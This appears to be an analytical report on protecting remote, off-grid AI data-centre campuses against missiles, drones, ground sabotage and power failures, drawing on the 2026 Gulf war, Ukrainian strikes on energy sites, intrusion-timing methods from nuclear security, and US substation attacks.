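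Point defence uses guns, short-range missiles or small interceptor drones against whatever gets past the area systems or flies too low for them. It does not depend on a site's neighbours, but the weapons and crews have to be there before an attack, with legal authority to shoot. One advantage of a solar campus is that point defence could protect the data halls and shared power equipment and leave most of the millions of panels uncovered.

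The UAE's record in 2026 shows what a strong combination of both can achieve. The country is small and rich, and had spent decades buying defences against Iran. It had American THAAD missiles to hit ballistic missiles at high altitude, Patriots and similar systems for lower altitudes, and Russian and Emirati short-range weapons for drones. Fighters and helicopters also hunted drones. Fainberg and Fadlon's *The UAE’s First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* cites official data showing that the UAE intercepted 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles between 28 February and the ceasefire of 8 April. The paper puts the interception rate for both drones and ballistic missiles consistently above 95%.

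That rate is hard to check. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noticed that after 10 March the UAE's defence ministry stopped separating the ballistic missiles it had intercepted from those that landed, and started reporting how many it had "engaged". In an earlier ministry count, which Defence Leaders published about ten days into the war, defenders had destroyed 1,359 of the 1,440 drones detected, or 94%. The other 81 fell inside the country, though some of those may have hit nothing important. In the same count, only two of 253 ballistic missiles came down on land.

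JINSA found a similar pattern across the region. Defenders in the Gulf and Israel intercepted more than 90% of missiles and drones, but drones were harder to detect and produced more than twice as many hits as missiles. The size of the attacks made this worse. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counted 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March alone, the day a drone hit the first AWS building. Stopping 94% of such an attack is a very good result for an army, but the owner of a building hit by one of the remaining drones or missiles may still lose most of a year's service, as AWS did.

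### Why cheap drones wear defences down

A Shahed-136 costs Iran roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). The PAC-3 MSE, an advanced Patriot interceptor, costs $3.9 million (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A defender who fires one at a Shahed therefore spends about 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

This popular comparison is a little misleading because it leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing load, including the chips. Spending $3.9 million to stop a warhead from hitting one would be an easy decision. The harder problem is that the missiles can't be replaced quickly at any price. The United States had 2,330 PAC-3 MSE interceptors before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 in its first 39 days, and a new one takes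 about three and a half years to arrive.

Interceptor stocks fell further after the fighting resumed. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported at the end of July that the United States had an estimated 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its pre-war inventory, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors. Some Gulf states had used an even larger share of their Patriot missiles. JINSA estimated, according to Fox News, that Bahrain had used up to 87%, the UAE and Kuwait about 75%, and Qatar about 40%.

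Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that smaller interceptor stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks over what they intercept. Nobody has published a list of which sites would be defended first, but airbases, cities and desalination plants would presumably come before a commercial data centre. A campus beside one of those sites might still benefit from the missiles guarding it, but one alone in the desert would not.

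Ukraine has a cheaper way to stop drones, using interceptor drones that typically cost $2,000 to $4,000 and destroy their targets more than 60% of the time, according to Ukrainian officials cited by CSIS. At a 60% success rate, a defender would use about 1.7 interceptors for each drone destroyed, at a cost of $3,300 to $6,700, well below the price of a Shahed. Ukraine made more than 100,000 interceptors in 2025, so supply need not limit their use as it does for Patriot missiles.

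These interceptors suit the defence of a remote campus better than Patriots do, but they are harder to use well than to buy. CSIS attributes Ukraine's results to trained crews, many kinds of sensor and software that assigns targets quickly. An isolated operator would need to keep all of this ready day and night, possibly for years without an attack. It still would not help against ballistic missiles, for which Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD.

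### How far away the attacker is

A remote site can still be within an enemy's range. The desert south of Abu Dhabi has few residents, yet Iran is only a few hundred kilometres away across the Gulf. A drone flying at 185 km/h covers 300 km in just over an hour and a half, and a cruise missile takes about 20 minutes. Iran can launch hundreds of cheap weapons at such a site and repeat the attack the next day, as it did elsewhere in the UAE.

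A campus in Nevada or the Chinese interior is much harder for a foreign state to reach. The attacker would need long-range missiles, aircraft, ships or submarines, or people already inside the country. The Modern War Institute's commentary suggests that sites in the United States and China have "a degree of protection" from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A long-range missile could reach Nevada, so much of that protection comes from the fear of starting a war with a nuclear power. That fear also protects city data centres in the same countries. Moving a data centre from Virginia to the desert makes it somewhat harder to reach with a short-range weapon fired from the sea but does little to protect it from an intercontinental missile.

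In a 2021 study, the Congressional Budget Office judged that attackers could strike the United States more easily with other weapons, such as a truck bomb, than with cruise missiles. At that time, no one had shown how much damage small drones could do far inside a large country.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks near airbases deep inside Russia. The farthest base hit, Belaya in Siberia, was about 4,300 km from Ukraine, according to Digital Today. A Shahed drone would take 23 hours to fly that far. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reported damaged or destroyed aircraft at four bases and a failed attack on a fifth, but the Soufan Center's *Is Ukraine's Drone Attack a Turning Point in the War?* (2025) says that all five were hit.

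Ukraine and Russia also dispute the amount of damage. Ukraine used 117 drones and claims to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, with losses of up to $7 billion, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Russia admits to 11 aircraft and $26 million, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb*. The $26 million figure looks implausibly low if Russia lost even a few large bombers. But on either count, thousands of kilometres of friendly territory did not protect the aircraft.

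Russia had layered air defences, but the drones took off so close to the bases that those systems had no time to react, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Long-range radar is of little use against a drone launched a few kilometres away. A remote American or Chinese campus would have the same problem, however far it was from the border.

The comparison with a data centre is imperfect because a parked bomber has a thin skin and stands in the open, whereas computers are inside a building, although much of their power and cooling equipment is outside. Ukraine also spent 18 months preparing, so an attack of this kind is hard to repeat at short notice. An interior campus is therefore more likely to face one surprise attack than the months of bombardment seen in the Gulf. Its operator would benefit more from short-range sensors, point defence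 and a close watch on nearby roads than from a large stock of Patriot missiles.

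## Sabotage on the ground: detection, delay and response

A saboteur or thief would probably reach a remote data centre by road, which is how Ukraine took its drones to the Russian airbases. No such sabotage is on record, so the evidence comes from an engineering method for protecting nuclear sites, shootings at American electricity substations, and threats and violence over data centres in or near US towns.

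### Timing an intrusion

The standard method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Sandia (2024) dates its first perimeter detection system to 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency now publishes its own guidance, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*.

The method compares the time an intruder needs to reach and sabotage the target with the time responders need to stop the attack. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a Sandia training text, divides the response into detecting the intruder, passing on the alarm, checking that it is genuine, calling out the guards and getting them into position. An alarm can prevent sabotage only if the guards arrive before the intruder finishes, which Sandia calls the principle of timely detection.

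A sensor therefore counts only if, when it triggers, the intruder still needs longer to finish than the responders need to arrive. The chance of interrupting the intruder in time is

*P*(interruption) = 1 − ∏(1 − *P*ᵢ)

where *P*ᵢ is the chance that sensor *i* detects the intruder. The term 1 − *P*ᵢ is the chance that the sensor misses, and ∏ means multiplying those chances together for all the sensors that count. The product is the chance that every one of them misses. Multiplying *P*(interruption) by the chance that the responders prevail once they arrive gives the overall effectiveness of the system.

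Suppose an intruder has to pass three sensors. The first has a 0.9 chance of detecting the intruder, and detection there leaves 12 minutes before the sabotage is complete. The second also has a 0.9 chance but leaves five minutes, and the third has a 0.95 chance and leaves two.

| Response | Sensors that count | Chance of timely interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Guards on site, 4 minutes | First and second | 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99 |
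| Police nearby, 8 minutes | First | 0.90 |
| Rural police, 40 minutes | None | 0 |

The third sensor is the most reliable, but it makes no difference in any row because it triggers too late. If the response takes 40 minutes, even perfect sensors at all three positions would give the operator no chance of stopping this intruder.

Guards who arrive quickly must also be able to stop the attack. If the guards on site would win half the time and the nearby police 90% of the time, overall effectiveness would be about 0.50 for the guards (0.99 × 0.5) and 0.81 for the police (0.9 × 0.9). In its early work, Sandia assumed that the first responders could at least delay attackers until more help came. In the rural example, guards who arrived after four minutes would have to delay them for another 36 minutes.

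Response times vary, so a response that is comfortably shorter than the delay on average will still sometimes be too slow. The simple formula ignores this. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a probabilistic version of the method for a programmable pocket calculator. If every time in the example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, the chance of timely interruption falls from 0.99 to about 0.95 for the guards on site and from 0.90 to about 0.75 for the nearby police. It rises from zero to only about 0.01 for the rural police.

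The formula also assumes that sensors fail independently. A dust storm could blind the cameras at every layer at once, much as one war disabled several AWS availability zones. Using different kinds of sensor reduces that risk.

Barriers also have to be placed where intruders will reach them after being detected. *PPS Design* (2025), a training course from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, gives this principle as "delay after detection". A fence outside the outermost sensor may deter a casual trespasser, but the time a determined intruder spends crossing it doesn't help the guards, because nobody has called them yet.

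### What isolation changes

The most obvious disadvantage of a remote site is its distance from the nearest police station. An operator can compensate by hiring guards. Keeping six on duty at all hours takes at least 25 people working 40-hour weeks (6 × 168 ÷ 40), or perhaps 30 after allowing for leave. At an assumed $100,000 each, 30 guards would cost $3 million a year, less than 0.01% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Cost is unlikely to prevent a large campus from having its own guards, although a 1 MW site might struggle to justify them.

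The other remedy is to detect the intruder sooner, which is easier on empty land. A person walking at 5 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover a kilometre, so moving the first sensor in the example a kilometre further out would double the warning from 12 minutes to 24. If rural police take 40 minutes to arrive, the sensor would have to be at least 2.4 km further out than in the example.

A solar campus could use its own panels to provide that distance. Data halls in the middle of a square campus 7.8 km across would be 3.9 km from the nearest point on the boundary, or about 47 minutes on foot. A sensor at the boundary would leave just enough time for police who were 40 minutes away. Putting the halls at the edge of the site, near the public road, would remove most of that walking time.

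A vehicle, by contrast, would cover the same 3.9 km in about six minutes at 40 km/h. The National Nuclear Security Administration's course therefore treats vehicle barriers as a way to keep vehicles out and force intruders onto predictable routes. Ditches and barriers would make the panel field much more useful as a buffer, as long as fire engines and repair crews could still get through.

Buying a separate buffer is less attractive than the low price of desert land suggests, because a strip one kilometre wide around the whole campus would cover about 35 square kilometres, more than half the area of the campus itself. A buffer around the halls alone would need far less land.

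Strangers also stand out more in empty country. Guards can't investigate all the people who pass a city data centre, who may number thousands a day, but they can reasonably check every unexpected vehicle on a private desert road. Open ground lets cameras see people well before they reach the fence, although rows of panels block the view once someone is inside. Much of this advantage disappears during construction, when large numbers of workers and lorries come and go.

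The boundary of a 1 GW solar campus is about 31 km long, which makes the site harder to defend. If the operator divided the boundary into 100-metre sections and the sensors in each section gave one false alarm a day, perhaps from an animal or the wind, the control room would receive about 310 a day, or one every four to five minutes.

Someone has to judge each of those alarms correctly before it counts as a detection. If a sensor triggers for 95% of intruders and staff recognise 95% of genuine alarms, the chance of detection is about 0.90. If frequent false alarms lead staff to recognise only half of the genuine ones, the chance drops to about 0.48 with the same sensor.

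### Guarding the halls tightly and the panels lightly

It would not make sense for an operator to guard all 31 km of boundary as closely as the door of a data hall. *PPS Design and Security Areas* (2025), part of the same course on protecting research reactors from sabotage, divides a site into zones whose protection increases towards the most important equipment. It also calls for balanced protection, making every route to the same target about equally difficult, because a heavy door adds little if the wall beside it is thin.

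On a solar campus, the panel field would be the lightly guarded outer zone. Breaking 1,000 of the five million panels in the December 2024 white paper's 500 MW design would cut the site's output by about 0.02%. At one panel a minute, this would take an attacker nearly 17 hours, so even a slow response would limit the damage.

The data halls and the power equipment that serves the whole site deserve much tighter protection than the outer field because an intruder there could do serious harm in minutes. If they fitted into two square kilometres, their boundary would be less than 6 km long, under a fifth of the site's full boundary. The operator could put its best sensors and barriers there and station guards close enough to respond in four minutes. In the outer field, it might be enough to have cameras, occasional patrols and a sensor line that gives early warning of anyone heading for the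 halls.

Large data centres already have much of the equipment for an inner zone. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, lists blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers. Some sites also use drones and wheeled robots for patrols. A security consultant Jones interviewed attributed these measures to a long-standing worry about terrorism, including car bombs. Patrol drones and robots can't detain anyone, but they could be especially useful on a long boundary because they can check an alarm several kilometres away while the guards stay near the halls.

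Thieves steal copper cable and sometimes panels from solar farms, often from sites with no staff at night. Losing a cable can disconnect many undamaged panels, so the lost output and repairs may cost the owner far more than the thief gets for the metal. An owner who protects the panel field only lightly accepts some of these losses, but still has reason to detect thefts, because a site where thieves come and go unnoticed would also give a saboteur time to look around.

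### Staff and contractors who are already inside

A fence does not stop an employee whose pass opens the gate. Suppose the attacker in the illustrative example is a technician who is allowed in the areas covered by the first two sensors. Only the third sensor would give a meaningful alarm, two minutes before the damage was complete. The guards need four minutes, so their chance of interrupting the attack in time falls from 0.99 to zero.

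Operators have to limit what each insider can do. They can check backgrounds, give people access only to the rooms they need for their work, and require two people for the most sensitive jobs. The small permanent staff of a remote campus might notice unusual behaviour sooner because they know each other. But the campus may also depend on visiting contractors for specialised repairs, and managers under pressure to restart a stopped cluster could be tempted to relax the rules.

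Some insiders never visit the site. In testimony to Congress, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies as *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery said that North Korean operatives had entered Fortune 500 companies by stealing identities and posing as IT workers. A person hired that way might have access to a data centre's systems from another continent.

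Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, as warning that compromising the cooling, fire suppression or access control could "essentially shut down all those computers". If the same person can also switch off sensors and unlock doors, the operator loses both detection and delay.

More than half of the industry workers in a 2026 survey by AFCOM, a data-centre trade association, named human threats as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure, Bloomberg Government reported. That answer combined internal and external threats, so it is unclear which worried them more.

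### What happened at two substations

The best American evidence on sabotage of isolated electrical equipment comes from Metcalf in California and Moore County in North Carolina. On 16 April 2013, attackers shot and damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, at a cost of more than $15 million. They left before police could stop them. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took nearly a month.

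On 3 December 2022, gunfire at two Moore County substations cut off power to about 45,000 customers. The utility did not finish restoring service until 7 December. The attack caused a much larger blackout than the Metcalf attack did because the local network could not adequately reroute power around the damaged equipment. An off-grid campus that relied on a single substation of its own could have a similar problem.

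The two attacks also show a limit of the timing method. Inner fences and strong doors delay an intruder who has to reach the equipment, but not someone shooting from outside. Solid walls around outdoor transformers and enough land to keep strangers at a distance are more useful against gunfire. An operator can usually get that land more easily in a desert than in a suburb.

After Metcalf, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered mandatory physical-security rules, which it approved in November 2014. They require utilities to identify their most critical transmission substations, assess the threats to them, and write a security plan that an outside expert reviews. The rules cover only sites whose loss could destabilise the wider grid. An off-grid campus has no connection to that grid, so it appears to fall outside the rules, however valuable its computers are.

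The attack in Moore County led to a review of those limits, but in 2023 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the rules, advised against extending the rules to more substations. North Carolina increased its penalties for damaging energy equipment the same year, which may deter some people but doesn't make repairs faster.

More recently, witnesses at a House energy hearing described physical attacks on the grid as cheap and highly damaging, according to a summary by Nimitz Tech (2026). They stressed fast detection, response and recovery, since nobody can prevent every attack. Remote sites where police are slow to arrive therefore have good reason to keep spare equipment as well as hire guards.

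### Threats and violence over US data centres

The clearest recent case of a planned attack on an American data centre is from 2021. A Texas man planned to blow up an Amazon site in Virginia and hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Man Arrested After Failed AWS Bomb Plot*. In January, someone reported alarming posts on a militia forum. The FBI arrested the man in April, after an undercover agent supplied fake explosives. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

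The 70% figure resembles a popular claim, which Montgomery repeated to Congress, that close to 70% of the world's internet traffic passes through Northern Virginia. Whether or not the claim is accurate, it may make the area more attractive to an attacker than an obscure campus in the desert. In this case the tip-off gave investigators more than two months to respond, far longer than any fence sensor could have given them. A similar warning would help a remote operator just as much, provided that someone noticed the threat and knew whom to tell.

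Most of the violence reported in 2026 was against people. In early April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had argued for a data centre at a local meeting days earlier. The councillor was unharmed. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers", and police described the shooting as an isolated incident, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026).

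Days later, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan of throwing it and then smashing glass doors at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the charges include attempted murder. Investigators link the attack to the suspect's fears about AI itself. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the violence.

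That month, sheriff's deputies in Imperial County, in the Californian desert, arrested a 22-year-old over alleged online threats to a data-centre developer. One project in the county would put a 950,000-square-foot building beside a residential neighbourhood. Many residents feared its effects on electricity, water and air quality, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). The county did not name the developer, so it is unclear whether the threats concerned that project.

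The disputes continued into the autumn. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, reported threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

Building far from houses would remove some of the grievances behind these disputes. It would do less to address the motives behind the Virginia plot, which involved hostility to the government, or the attack on Altman's home. A remote site also doesn't protect the officials who approve it or the executives who run the company, since most of them live and work in towns. There are too few cases to predict where future attackers will go, but in all of these the intended target was easy for an individual to reach.

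On 23 September 2026, arsonists attacked a ground station in Poland belonging to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* describes a widening investigation abroad. The arrests do not establish how many people took part, but investigators evidently suspect more than one local arsonist. An organised network that can operate across borders would also have less trouble reaching a remote desert site.

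Operators have become more attentive to physical security. Bloomberg Government reported in April that the FBI had increased its contact with data-centre owners and that some sites had acquired robot guard dogs. Salute, which sells security services to data centres, described "an incredible uptick" in enquiries, but it profits from such demand, so its account is weaker evidence than the FBI's outreach. Data-centre companies were in regular contact with the FBI's office in Northern Virginia, where the industry is concentrated. The operator of a lone campus in another state might have to build that relationship from scratch.

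### Who sets the standard

On 29 April 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee discussed how to protect data centres. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats* (2026), the hearing's purpose was to examine whether the Department of Homeland Security had the powers, money and structure to defend communications and IT systems. The chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that current arrangements leave unclear which federal agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre.

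According to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*, several witnesses favoured making data centres a separate critical-infrastructure sector, as the United Kingdom has done. Montgomery suggested a combined sector for data centres and cloud providers because the same companies own much of both. Scott Algeier, who runs an information-sharing group for IT companies, replied that data centres were already part of the government's discussions on critical infrastructure.

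A new designation would not by itself put more guards at a remote site. The likely lead agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was also understaffed. Montgomery cited CISA's estimate that 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, and said the president's budget would cut another $707 million. In 2025 the administration suspended a council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed their weaknesses with the government. Bloomberg Government reported that CISA had planned to study how the loss of a data centre might affect hospitals and other services, but that a government shutdown halted the work.

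The same subcommittee held another hearing on 4 June, but it was about AI's role in cyber attack and defence, not the physical protection of data centres (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Some former officials and industry insiders want data centres to have security closer to that of nuclear plants. Nuclear regulators specify the kind of attacker a plant must be able to resist, which helps engineers decide how long its defences must delay an intruder and how many guards it needs. American data centres have no equivalent standard. As of late April, the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted security rules specific to data centres, so owners were still deciding for themselves how quickly someone should be able to respond to an intruder.

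## Solar fields, batteries and engines with no grid behind them

A month after a drone first hit an AWS building, the industry group Dii Desert Energy argued that data centres in the Middle East should stop depending on the public grid. Aruffo (2026), in *Dii Editorial Q1 2026*, proposes running them on their own solar panels, wind turbines and storage. Batteries would supply power at night, and engines burning hydrogen made with renewable power would cover longer gaps. A data centre built this way would keep running if an enemy attacked the grid. Dii developed the idea in a joint report with the engine maker INNIO, so both have an interest in it.

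Such a site would avoid grid blackouts like Ukraine's. After Russian attacks on 20 and 23 January 2026, up to 85% of the country's electricity consumers lost power at once, according to Euromaidan Press' *Solar can’t stop Ukraine’s blackouts*. The Gulf strikes support Dii's case less well, because Iran hit the data centres themselves, and firefighters shut off the first UAE building's generators along with its mains supply.

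Leaving the grid can also make power less reliable when there are no attacks. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, or roughly six hours of outage a year. Crusoe's solar and battery site in Nevada has 99.2% availability, or about 70 hours of outage a year. An operator would therefore do better off-grid only if attacks on the grid added more than about 64 hours of outages a year. That threshold would be higher for a grid-connected site with good backup generators. Grist's *As Russia attacks Ukraine’s grid, solar offers a path to resilience* describes scheduled power cuts lasting hours in parts of Kyiv, which are probably well past the threshold, while Nevada is not. A site that normally uses the grid but can disconnect from it avoids having to choose.

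The best evidence on how an off-grid power plant would fare in an attack comes from damage to Ukrainian solar plants, an accidental failure at a gas-powered site in Virginia, and the known electrical limits of engines and inverters.

### Damage to the panels

Installers connect panels in series to form strings, then connect several strings to each inverter. An explosion that destroys one corner of a field should reduce output by roughly that corner's share. Scattered damage can reduce output by more than the broken panels' share, because one broken panel may stop the current through its whole string.

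On 28 May 2022, Russian missiles damaged 416 panels and four inverters at Merefa, a 3.9 MW plant near Kharkiv, according to pv magazine's *Ukrainian solar plant partly resumes operations after bombing* (2022). At 325 watts each, those panels made up about 3.5% of the plant's capacity. Within five days, staff had disconnected the damaged strings and the plant was supplying 1.8 MW, only 46% of its capacity.

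Scattered fragments could explain much of the difference. The plant had about 12,000 panels. If each string had 20 panels and every broken panel was in a different string, the 416 breakages would have stopped 8,320 panels, or 69% of the plant. If all the damage was in neighbouring strings, it would have stopped only about 3.5%. The real pattern was presumably in between, and cloud may also have reduced the output. A crew can reverse such losses fairly easily by removing the broken panels and joining the good ones into new strings.

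Crews did that at Tryfonivska, a 10 MW plant in the Kherson region that Russian forces occupied for seven months in 2022. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, reports in *Tryfonivska SPP, the first liberated renewables facilities, resumes electricity generation after de-occupation* (2023) that about 20% of the panels were damaged, yet the plant restarted at no more than 15% of its capacity. Belousova's *The deoccupied Trifonivska SPP was partially started in the Kherson region* reports that the shelling had also damaged a transformer and that only 48 of 185 inverters were available. Soldiers had stolen panels, deminers had not finished checking the ground, and the damaged local grid could not accept full output.

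Recovery took months. The plant reached 50% of capacity by 28 March (DTEK Renewables, 2023) and was at 70% on 3 May (DTEK Renewables, 2023). An off-grid campus would not have to wait for repairs to the public network, but unexploded munitions could delay its crews just as long.

Power Engineering International's *DTEK Renewables restores power to war-damaged Ukraine solar plant* (2023) gives a rosier account of Tryfonivska, in which DTEK restored the plant within a few weeks in October 2022, but DTEK's own notices are more detailed and more believable. The article is more useful on Niko Solar, a plant in the Mykolaiv region where shelling damaged 90% of the generating equipment and short circuits then started fires that made the damage worse. About 20 people, working daily and moving the equipment by hand, restored 3 MW, about 60% of the plant, in 40 days.

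That is about 270 days of one person's work per megawatt. At that rate, 1,000 workers would need about nine months to restore 1 GW of panels. A large campus could use machines and would probably finish much faster, but only if it could bring in and house a large crew.

The best result came from two DTEK solar farms, totalling 400 MW, that Russia attacked in spring 2024. ABC News' *Ukraine has seen success in building clean energy* reports that the attacks destroyed many panels and some transformers, and that DTEK had the farms working again in seven days.

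| Plant | Capacity | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merefa | 3.9 MW | 3.5% of panels, four inverters | 46% within five days |
| Tryfonivska | 10 MW | About 20% of panels, a transformer, many inverters | 15% in January 2023, 70% in May |
| Niko Solar | About 5 MW | 90% of generating equipment | About 60% after 40 days of work |
| Two DTEK farms | 400 MW | Many panels, some transformers | Working again in seven days |

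These cases suggest that the share of broken panels is a poor guide to the initial loss of power, and that a well-supplied owner can repair a solar farm quickly if the fighting has moved elsewhere.

About 30% of the 8 GW of solar that Ukraine had in 2022 is now destroyed, under Russian occupation or unaccounted for, according to Grist. This figure is a poor guide to how well panels survive bombardment, because it can include undamaged plants in occupied territory. In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry claimed a drone strike on a solar plant in the Dnipropetrovsk region, according to RT's *ВС России поразили используемую ВСУ электростанцию в Днепропетровской области* (2026), but gave no damage figures.

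A manager at Yasno, an electricity supplier that installs solar panels, told Grist that the panels are "very easy to restore", but repairs depend on spare parts, which an attack can also destroy. In August 2026 a Russian attack burned down one of Yasno's warehouses and damaged most of the solar equipment inside, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike destroys one of YASNO's warehouses*. Yasno had enough stock elsewhere to keep working, but a remote campus that kept all its spare inverters in one shed could lose them in the same attack as the installed ones.

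### Transformers and batteries

A solar campus is more fragile wherever many panels depend on the same piece of equipment. If a campus collects power through ten equal transformers, destroying 1% of its panels in neighbouring strings would cut output by about 1%. Losing one transformer would cut output by 10% even with every panel intact, and losing a control system shared by all ten could stop the whole site.

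DTEK could hardly have restored its two farms in a week without quick access to replacement transformers. Other buyers may wait much longer for them. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that delivery times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A remote site therefore benefits more from buying spare transformers than from spending the same amount on spare panels, which are plentiful.

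Batteries take up far less land than panels, so one explosion could destroy a larger share of them. Fire can also spread between batteries, because a burning cell can heat its neighbours until they ignite. In January 2025 an accidental fire at Moss Landing in California put a 300 MW battery installation, housed in a single building, out of service. Most newer designs use separate containers with gaps between them, which should confine a fire to a small part of the system.

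There is little evidence of what a military strike does to a large battery site. DTEK has tried to limit the risk by spreading its batteries across Ukraine. TaiyangNews' *Battery Storage Supporting Grid Resilience In Ukraine* describes six sites that together deliver 200 MW and store 400 MWh. DTEK's chief executive said in an interview quoted by the company that renewable power is "all dispersed, making it much harder to target".

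That argument does not apply well to a data centre campus. Its panels cover many square kilometres, but they are all in one place and serve one customer. A 1 GW campus also needs 18 GWh of batteries for an ordinary night, which is 45 times what DTEK has across its six sites. The operator could at least divide the batteries into groups and place the groups several kilometres apart among the panels. This would need more cable and more guards than one compact battery yard, but one fire or warhead could no longer destroy most of the storage.

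### Engines that share a pipeline

Gas generation can also be divided among many engines. Holbrook and colleagues describe an OpenAI campus in Texas with more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, so losing one would remove less than 0.2% of its generating capacity. The usual weakness of a gas plant is its fuel supply, because engines that share one pipeline all stop if the gas is cut off.

Holbrook and colleagues write that one gas pipeline typically isn't enough. They recommend a fuel system that can survive a failure, through separate pipelines, duplicate pipework on the site, stored liquefied gas, or engines that can burn a second fuel. If the gas arrives at too low a pressure, the plant also needs spare compressors.

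Lorries can bring compressed gas to a site before its pipeline is ready, but they would struggle to replace a large pipeline. Holbrook and colleagues give an example in which 150 million cubic feet of gas a day runs about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, a 1 GW plant would burn about 200 million cubic feet a day. If a large trailer carries 400,000 cubic feet, the site would need 500 deliveries a day, or about one every three minutes. Lorries could keep the cooling, the control room and a few data halls running, or fully supply a small site.

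Solar panels have an advantage here because they need no fuel deliveries. They also seem easier to repair than large conventional power stations. DTEK's chief executive told ABC News that a thermal plant damaged about as badly as the two solar farms took three to four months to rebuild. The comparison is imprecise, and DTEK had renewable projects to promote, but the wider Ukrainian record also shows slow repairs at large plants.

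Russian attacks damaged more than 9 GW of Ukraine's thermal and hydroelectric capacity in the 2025–26 heating season, and workers had restored just over 4 GW by early April (Kyrychenko, 2026, *Ukrainian energy workers restore more than 4 GW of generation*). Three DTEK thermal plants stopped generating after one night of attacks in November (Xinhua, 2026, *Ukraine says Russia attacked energy infrastructure overnight with roughly 300 drones*).

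The Trypillia plant near Kyiv has taken even longer to recover. Russian strikes destroyed it in April 2024, and further attacks and an embezzlement scandal then disrupted the repairs. Russia hit it again in November 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Energy company warns of 'extremely serious' consequences*.

Some of this difference reflects Russia's choice of targets. Large thermal plants heat and light whole cities, so Russia has good reason to attack them repeatedly, but it has little reason to fire a second missile at a 5 MW solar farm. An attacker might consider a solar campus with tens of billions of dollars of chips worth many missiles. A yard of several hundred engines also differs from a coal plant with a few huge boilers and turbines. Crews could replace the engines one at a time, so repairs would probably take less time than at Trypillia if the switchgear and gas supply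 had survived.

### Keeping the frequency steady

Even if enough generators survive an attack, an off-grid site may not be able to keep them running. Alternating current in the US completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects generators and computers, which can black out the site.

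The energy stored in the spinning machinery slows that fall. Engineers call this effect inertia and measure it in seconds: an inertia of four seconds means that the stored energy could supply the machines' full rated output for four seconds. Immediately after a sudden loss of generation, the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × Δ*P* ÷ (2*H*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the shortfall as a fraction of rated output and *H* is the inertia in seconds. Suppose an attack removes 20% of an island's generation. With an inertia of four seconds, the frequency falls by 60 × 0.2 ÷ 8 = 1.5 Hz per second. If equipment disconnects at 57.5 Hz, the operator's automatic controls have about 1.7 seconds to add power or reduce the load. With an inertia of one second, they have about 0.4.

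The public grid can absorb much larger shocks because it has many generators. On 22 July 2026 a transmission fault in Virginia led data centres to switch more than 3 GW of load to backup power almost at once. That was about 3% of the regional grid's load, and operators restored stability within minutes without a widespread blackout, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. At an off-grid campus, one damaged data hall could be a fifth of the load. Its sudden disconnection would push the frequency up, and the generators would have to cut their output just as quickly.

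AI computers make this harder even when nothing is damaged. At xAI's first Colossus site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Such swings can twist generator shafts and wear them out. xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. A gas-powered campus that lost such batteries in an attack might have to stop training or run it more gently, even if its turbines were undamaged.

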